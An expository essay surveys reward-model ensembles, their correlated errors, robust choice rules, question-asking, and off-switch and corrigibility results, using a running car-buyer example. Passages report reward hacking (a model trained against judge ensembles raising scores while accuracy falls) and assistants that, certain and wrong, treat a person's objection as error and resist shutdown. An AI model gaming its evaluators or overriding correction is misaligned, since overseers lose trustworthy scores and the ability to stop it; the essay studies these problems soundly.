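Representing uncertainty takes less computation with an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. Developers average the models' scores and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Bayesian methods. Each method gives a response a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The paper measures how often confident predictions are false, which is the failure that matters most here. It finds that the size and starting point of the underlying language model affect performance most. All the methods it compares assume the Bradley-Terry formula.

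An ensemble whose members share a form can't reveal that the form is wrong. Suppose an assistant learns four weighted sums from the threshold buyer's answer about A and B, with safety weights of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Only the last sum scores C above D. All four score G above H, by between 2 and 3.5 points, but the buyer prefers H.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI judges that score responses. Suppose every judge gives long responses two points too many. The scores are exactly what they would be if long responses were two points better, so the designers cannot tell the two cases apart by any analysis of the scores or of the disagreement between judges. They need outside evidence of quality.

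Averaging removes only the errors that differ between judges. If *J* judges have equally large errors and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, they are worth

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were worth about 1.5. The formula turns that into a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the audit measured errors against another AI judge, and that judge's own random errors look like errors the four have in common.

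*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model trained on the average score of an ensemble of reward models. If developers draw the reward models independently from the same training process, then as the ensemble grows, the language model's performance approaches what it would be with that process's average reward model. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* members, so quadrupling the ensemble halves the gap. However, if the average reward model is biased, the language model learns the bias, and a larger ensemble makes it do so more reliably.

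Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looks at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, as did models from the same developer.
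- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on maths problems with an ensemble of models as judges. Accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the judges' scores kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had found patterns of bad reasoning that most of them endorsed.

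Ensembles still help a little. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among up to 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, all written by a small language model that was rarely right. Choosing the answer with the highest average score across all five judges gave a correct answer 10 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the best single judge, though a difference that small could be chance. Using five judges instead of one gave a statistically significant gain of about three percentage points when averaged over all the judges and over different numbers of candidate answers. The candidates included a correct answer for about 37 percent of the problems, so the judges usually missed it. None of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores clearly beat the plain average.

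These studies don't isolate the effect of a shared preference model. The judges also have similar training data and architectures, and most of the tests have right answers and don't concern anyone's values. But the studies do show that members of real ensembles often fail together, which is reason enough not to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

For the car buyer, adding one threshold model to the four weighted sums would at least produce a disagreement about G and H, but somebody has to think of thresholds first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) proposes a check that needs no correct answers. Two contradictory judgements can't both be right, so counting the contradictions that several models share gives a minimum for their shared error. The check misses shared errors that are consistent with one another, such as those the four weighted sums make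 about the threshold buyer.

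## Acting when the models disagree

The car buyer has said only that A (6,4) is better than B (4,6). The weighted sums, lexicographic rules and threshold rules that fit her answer disagree about nearly two thirds of the pairs that dominance doesn't settle, but she still has to choose a car. An assistant can give her a shortlist, guard against the worst case, ask her another question, or leave the decision to her.

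### Keeping a shortlist

The simplest shortlist contains every undominated option. Suppose a dealer has eleven cars whose two scores add up to 10, from (10,0) to (0,10). In every consistent model, (10,0) beats the five cars with a safety score of 4 or less, so the assistant can drop those five and shortlist the other six.

A stricter test keeps only the options that come first in at least one model. Weighted sums and the safety-first rule put (10,0) first, and the threshold rules put either (5,5) or (6,4) first, depending on where the threshold lies. The test keeps these three cars and removes (7,3), although no single car beats (7,3) in every model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses both tests, which correspond to what decision theorists call maximality and E-admissibility.

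Both tests need only each model's ranking of the cars, not how much higher it rates one than another. However, they produce a shortlist, which can be long, and someone still has to choose from it. The stricter test shortens the list but may discard a compromise that no model ranks first and that a person unsure of her priorities might have chosen.

### The worst case and the largest regret

To narrow the choice to one car, the assistant has to compare values across models. Assume for now that the buyer uses a weighted sum, so the weight on safety lies between 1/2 and 1. Suppose also that she must choose between H (6,6) and a new car, Q (8,1).

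Maximising the worst case means choosing the car whose lowest possible total is highest. H always totals 6, while Q's total can be as low as 4.5, so the assistant picks H. This rule ignores the 8 points that Q would earn if she cares only about safety.

Regret is the difference in points between the car she gets and the best one she could have had. Her regret could be as high as 2 points with H but at most 1.5 with Q, so an assistant that minimises the largest regret picks Q. Suppose the dealer then offers a third car, R (5,10).

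| Car | Total at weight 1/2 | Total at weight 1 | Largest regret without R | Largest regret with R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H (6,6) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Q (8,1) | 4.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 3 |
| R (5,10) | 7.5 | 5 | – | 3 |

The assistant now switches from Q to H because of a car it doesn't recommend. This is a well-known oddity of minimising regret, and it means a seller could influence the recommendation by adding cars to the list.

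Both rules also depend on the unit of value. The totals above assume that the weights add up to 1. The designers could instead count a point of safety as 1 and a point of savings as somewhere between 0 and 1. This leaves every model's ranking of the cars unchanged, but the two rules swap their choices, because H's lowest total is now 6 and Q's is 8, while the largest regret is 2 for H and 3 for Q.

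Lexicographic rules have no unit for measuring loss. The safety-first rule ranks C (7,2) above D (6,9) but doesn't specify how much the buyer loses by getting D. Weights of 11 and 1 reproduce the rule's ranking of cars with whole-number scores and make the loss 4 points. Weights of 101 and 1 give the same ranking but a loss of 94 points. If she uses the threshold rule instead, she loses 7 points of savings by getting C. An assistant that minimises the largest regret would therefore recommend D with the first weights and C with the second, and her choices between cars with whole-number scores could not show which weights are right.

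The designers can put all the models on one scale, for instance by giving the best available option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. If only C and D are available, the wrong car is then a loss of 1 under every model, and the rule can't choose between C and D. Wang (2024), in *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information*, normalises the value functions before taking the worst case and also assumes diminishing returns. This makes the problem manageable, but assuming diminishing returns excludes the car buyer's threshold, where value stays flat and then jumps.

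Guarding against the worst case can change many decisions. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, compared this approach with using the average weights. The two methods chose differently in 10 of 16 comparisons about clinic appointments and in 5 of 6 about emergency departments. The weights came from language models playing the parts of patients and staff, and the models' choices between emergency department plans depended largely on which plan came first, so the study doesn't show that guarding against the worst case leads to better decisions.

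### Training a language model for the worst case

Win rates are one possible common unit, though they leave out how much better the preferred response is. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, start from an estimate of how often people prefer each response to every other. They then consider every pattern of preferences within a set distance of that estimate, including circular ones that no Bradley-Terry model can produce. They aim to train a language model with the highest possible win rate against its strongest competitor under the least favourable pattern.

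The first test used 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. One response beat another only 51.5 to 54 percent of the time, so a slight change in preferences could reverse the result. When preferences could move as far in the test as in training, the robust method did better than a standard one on all 60 prompts. It closed 91 to 97 percent of the gap between the standard method and the best achievable worst-case result. But when preferences could move only a little, the version trained for the greatest distance did worse on average than the standard method.

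In the second experiment, three simulated groups judged continuations of film reviews. One group liked detail, another brevity and the third a balanced view. The researchers tested different mixtures of the three groups, and the robust method beat the standard one on at least 77 percent of the mixtures in every setting they tried. The robust method worked best when it hedged against small shifts from the training mixture, even when the test mixtures shifted much further.

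For the third experiment, they trained a language model to write summaries and had three other language models judge them. The judges preferred the robust version on 58 to 73 percent of the prompts in five of six comparisons, and the sixth was a tie. Ahmed and colleagues point out that none of these experiments verifies their mathematical guarantee, and no people judged any of the responses. The guarantee depends on the familiar condition that people's actual preferences lie within the chosen distance of the estimate.

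### Asking

Asking another question is sometimes more useful than applying a clever rule for choosing while the models disagree. Asking the buyer to compare G (10,5) and H (6,6) separates the threshold rule from the other two forms, and the answer can also settle the choice between C (7,2) and D (6,9).

- If she picks H, only threshold rules remain. C and D both reach any threshold that fits her first answer, so D is better.
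- If she picks G, C and D stay open. The safety-first rule favours C, while weighted sums can favour either car.

Even the less helpful answer makes the assistant more likely to recommend the car she prefers. If the three forms are equally probable at the start and a threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 10, an assistant that recommends the more probable car without asking picks C and is wrong 48 percent of the time. Asking about G and H first reduces that to 31 percent. Asking about C and D directly would reveal which she prefers, if she can answer, but a system that makes thousands of decisions can't ask about each one.

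Watching what she does is less trouble for her but also has limits. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an assistant can't become certain of someone's goal from a single action if every action that is best for that goal is also best for another. Suppose two goals are equally probable. The first has one best action, and the second has that action and one other. If people are equally likely to choose any of their best actions, seeing the shared action raises the probability of the first goal only to two thirds.

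A system that has learned some of a person's priorities well and others badly can focus its questions on the ones it learned badly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied this with robot arms. Somebody showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. The method sorts the criteria into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught badly and those that don't matter for the task. It keeps the estimated weights for the first group, starts afresh on the second and sets the third close to zero. Then it looks for the pair of movements whose comparison should reveal most about the remaining uncertainty, usually a pair that differs on a neglected criterion.

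In simulations, this did 13 percent better on average than a standard method after five questions and 11 percent better after ten. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, in which some questions included a sentence naming the criterion the robot was unsure about. Better starting weights and the added sentence each improved what the robot learned, and combining them helped more. People found the questions easier with the sentence but didn't clearly prefer having it, and one said they liked balancing the criteria themselves.

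The simulations support that participant's point. Answers that focused on a neglected criterion gave no information about how to trade it off against the others, so when the demonstrations had neglected only one criterion, the advantage of focusing shrank as the questions continued. The user study also gave participants their objectives and told the robot which criterion was uncertain, so it tested how well people could convey an assigned goal, not whether the method could discover their own. The method also assumes a weighted sum throughout, so it can find a missing weight but does not look for a threshold.

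### Letting people say that they can't decide

A question only helps if the person has an answer. Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when people are undecided and a system makes them choose anyway. Their simulated people chose which of five candidates should receive something, and gave each of five features a different weight. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight on feature *j*, and *d*ⱼ the first candidate's lead over the second on it. Flanigan and Si distinguish two kinds of indecision:

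- **Indifference.** The sum of *w*ⱼ|*d*ⱼ| over all features is small, so neither choice has much in its favour.
- **Conflict.** That sum is large, but the sum of *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ is close to zero by comparison, because strong considerations on the two sides nearly cancel.

The learner assumed that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. The simulated people did so when they had a clear preference, but not when they were undecided. The next table shows how much value the learner's final choices lost, as a share of the range between the best and worst candidates.

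| What undecided people do | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature that separates the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error, which is more than the average losses suggest. With the second, lexicographic habit, the learner gave too much weight to the most important feature in 38 of 40 runs. Such errors seldom change which candidate comes first, so they do little damage on average, but the last column matters more than the average to someone waiting for a kidney.

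The alternative is to accept "I can't decide" as an answer. This answer is very informative because it means the person's weights are close to values that would give the two options equal totals. Suppose the car buyer uses a weighted sum and can't decide between two cars whenever their totals are within a quarter of a point. If she can't decide between C and D, the weight on safety is between 0.84 and 0.91. If she had to choose and picked D, the weight could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.875.

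In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that a learner needed far fewer questions when people could report indecision. When people were moderately indecisive, a learner that used these reports reduced the total error in the weights, which can be as high as 2, to below 0.05 after about 25 questions. When people were forced to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers left an error of 0.34. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

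These gains rely on people reporting their indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "I can't decide" to avoid the effort of thinking. The reports might also help less if the system picked its questions at random. When indecision was extremely common, forced choices with ideal answers did better. The learner's model also correctly assumed that the simulated people used weighted sums, so the results don't show whether reports of indecision would help it find the right form.

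### Handing the decision back

An assistant that can't decide what to do could propose an action and let the person refuse. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) introduced a simple model of this, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person switch it off.

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to order a car for the buyer. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the order is worth 10 points to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Ordering at once is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she always knows what is best for her, deferring to her is worth 6, because she accepts the good order and stops the bad one. If she decides wrongly one time in five, deferring is worth 4. If she decides wrongly two times in five, deferring is worth 2, the same as ordering at once.

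Now suppose the assistant is certain that the order is worth 10 points. If she errs one time in five, deferring is worth only 8, so the assistant orders the car without giving her the chance to stop it. Benavoli and colleagues prove the general pattern for an assistant that learns a person's values from her stated preferences:

| | She never errs | She sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is certain of her values | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
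| The assistant is uncertain | Deferring is always best | It depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how often she errs |

They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned from 30 noisy preferences. The assistant never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the person's values, but it sometimes did when it kept even a rough measure of its uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had shown that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, for any distribution of beliefs and errors.

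Deferring becomes less attractive if it burdens the person. An assistant that is certain of her values then never defers, however small the burden, even if she never errs. In the car example, a 3-point burden would reduce the value of consulting a buyer who errs one time in five from 4 points to 1, and ordering at once would be better.

Forced comparisons make this worse by making a reasonable person look error-prone. Suppose the buyer has no fixed trade-off between safety and savings, and weighs them afresh whenever a questionnaire makes her choose. Her safety weight averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks C over D if the weight is above 7/8, which happens about 23 percent of the time, and otherwise picks D. She never reverses a choice in which one car is better on both scores. But an assistant that assumes one fixed trade-off will treat her reversals between C and D as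 mistakes, and if it is also certain of its estimate, it won't defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people say that two options are incomparable, and they have the assistant learn a separate value function for each consideration. If the person is consistent on each consideration, no other option dominates deferring. But acting at once may also be undominated, so the assistant may defer but doesn't have to. The choice of shortlist test can also matter. In a related case, where the person can't tell two acts apart, the first test requires even the worst result of deferring to match the alternatives, while the stricter test requires only the best result to match them.

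### An assistant that is certain and wrong

The results about deference assume that the person's true values are among those the assistant considers possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function breaks this assumption, and the system loses its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

An assistant that considers only weighted sums is certain that the car buyer prefers G to H, because every model it considers plausible ranks G higher. If she actually has a threshold and tries to stop it from ordering G, it has to treat her objection as a mistake, so it doesn't defer to her as it would have if it had been unsure what she preferred.

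*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) also finds that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant criteria obeys more. The paper recommends erring towards the more complex model. A robot with the right criteria, fitting its model by maximum likelihood, should nearly always obey the first order it gets, so early disobedience suggests that something is missing. A robot that detects this can then become more obedient.

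Benavoli and colleagues answer part of the objection. Their value functions can take almost any smooth shape, so the assistant doesn't have to assume a weighted sum. They also reply to concerns that people make mistakes, that people might lie, and that the calculations are too hard to do exactly. But in their proofs they still assume that the assistant starts with a correct description of which values are possible and how people err. They accept that differences between the person's and the assistant's beliefs about the world undermine the guarantees, and they leave this problem to future work.

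For shutdown commands, they also propose making obedience lexically prior to everything else. No finite bonus for obeying is large enough if the number of tasks is unlimited. If a task can be worth up to 10 points, a bonus of 11 keeps the assistant from resisting shutdown to finish one task, but not to finish two tasks worth 20 points together. An infinite bonus makes all tasks equally valuable, so the assistant can't choose between them. A lexicographic rule avoids both problems by comparing options first on whether they comply with the current instruction, and only then on how well they accomplish the task.

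The instruction must be part of the rule, because an assistant that simply valued being off would try to cause its own shutdown, and one that valued being on would try to prevent it. Benavoli and colleagues also advise against learning this priority from people's preferences. If the data don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the assistant will learn to favour whichever outcome was more common.

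A built-in priority is close to Carey's proposal to rely on one small verified component instead of a correct model of everything a person values. It works for shutdown because the command is fairly clear. Benavoli and colleagues note that a similar priority on "do not kill" could stop a robot from ever driving a car, since every drive carries some risk of killing somebody. A priority on shutdown also doesn't help the buyer whose assistant is about to order G, unless she switches the assistant off altogether.

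### What caution costs

Suppose the buyer owns one of two cars, and the assistant may exchange it for the other. A confident assistant uses the weighted sum with a weight of 0.75 on safety. A cautious assistant considers all three forms and exchanges the car only if every consistent model ranks the other car higher. The comparison covers the 3,025 pairs that dominance leaves open and assumes that she is equally likely to own either car in a pair.

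| Assistant | Buyer's actual rule | She gets a worse car | She misses a better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Threshold of 5 | 16% | 19% |
| Cautious | Threshold of 5 | 0% | 32% |
| Confident | Weight of 0.75 on safety | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious | Weight of 0.75 on safety | 0% | 30% |

The cautious assistant never makes things worse, but the buyer still ends up with the inferior car almost a third of the time. For the threshold buyer, that is nearly as often as with the wrong model. Caution is therefore most useful when a bad exchange does more harm than a missed good one, for instance because the exchange can't be undone. When the confident assistant happens to have the right model, being cautious instead only means missing good exchanges.

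Asking a few questions takes little effort and can help a lot. If the cautious assistant first asks about G and H, the share of missed improvements falls from 32 to 9 percent for the threshold buyer and from 30 to 19 percent for the other buyer. But the burden grows with the number of questions. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of comparisons per person realistic, and many tens or hundreds burdensome. Merker and colleagues found that answering questions took far less physical effort than guiding a robot by hand, but the difference in overall workload wasn't statistically significant.

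Delaying a decision also has drawbacks. Benavoli and colleagues describe a retailer that gets a refund request and can pay it, refuse it, or have the product sent back for inspection. Inspection provides more information, but the retailer pays for shipping and the customer waits.

Doing nothing favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement, even though it can look neutral. In Benavoli and colleagues' model with several value functions, the person keeps the status quo unless the alternative is clearly better, so change becomes rarer as the considerations conflict more. Doing nothing can also be plainly wrong. If the models disagree about which of two patients should get a donated kidney, and the allocation system withholds it until they agree, the kidney may go to waste. Any model that assigns value to saving a life ranks that outcome below giving the kidney to either patient, so the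 system should choose one, by lot if necessary.
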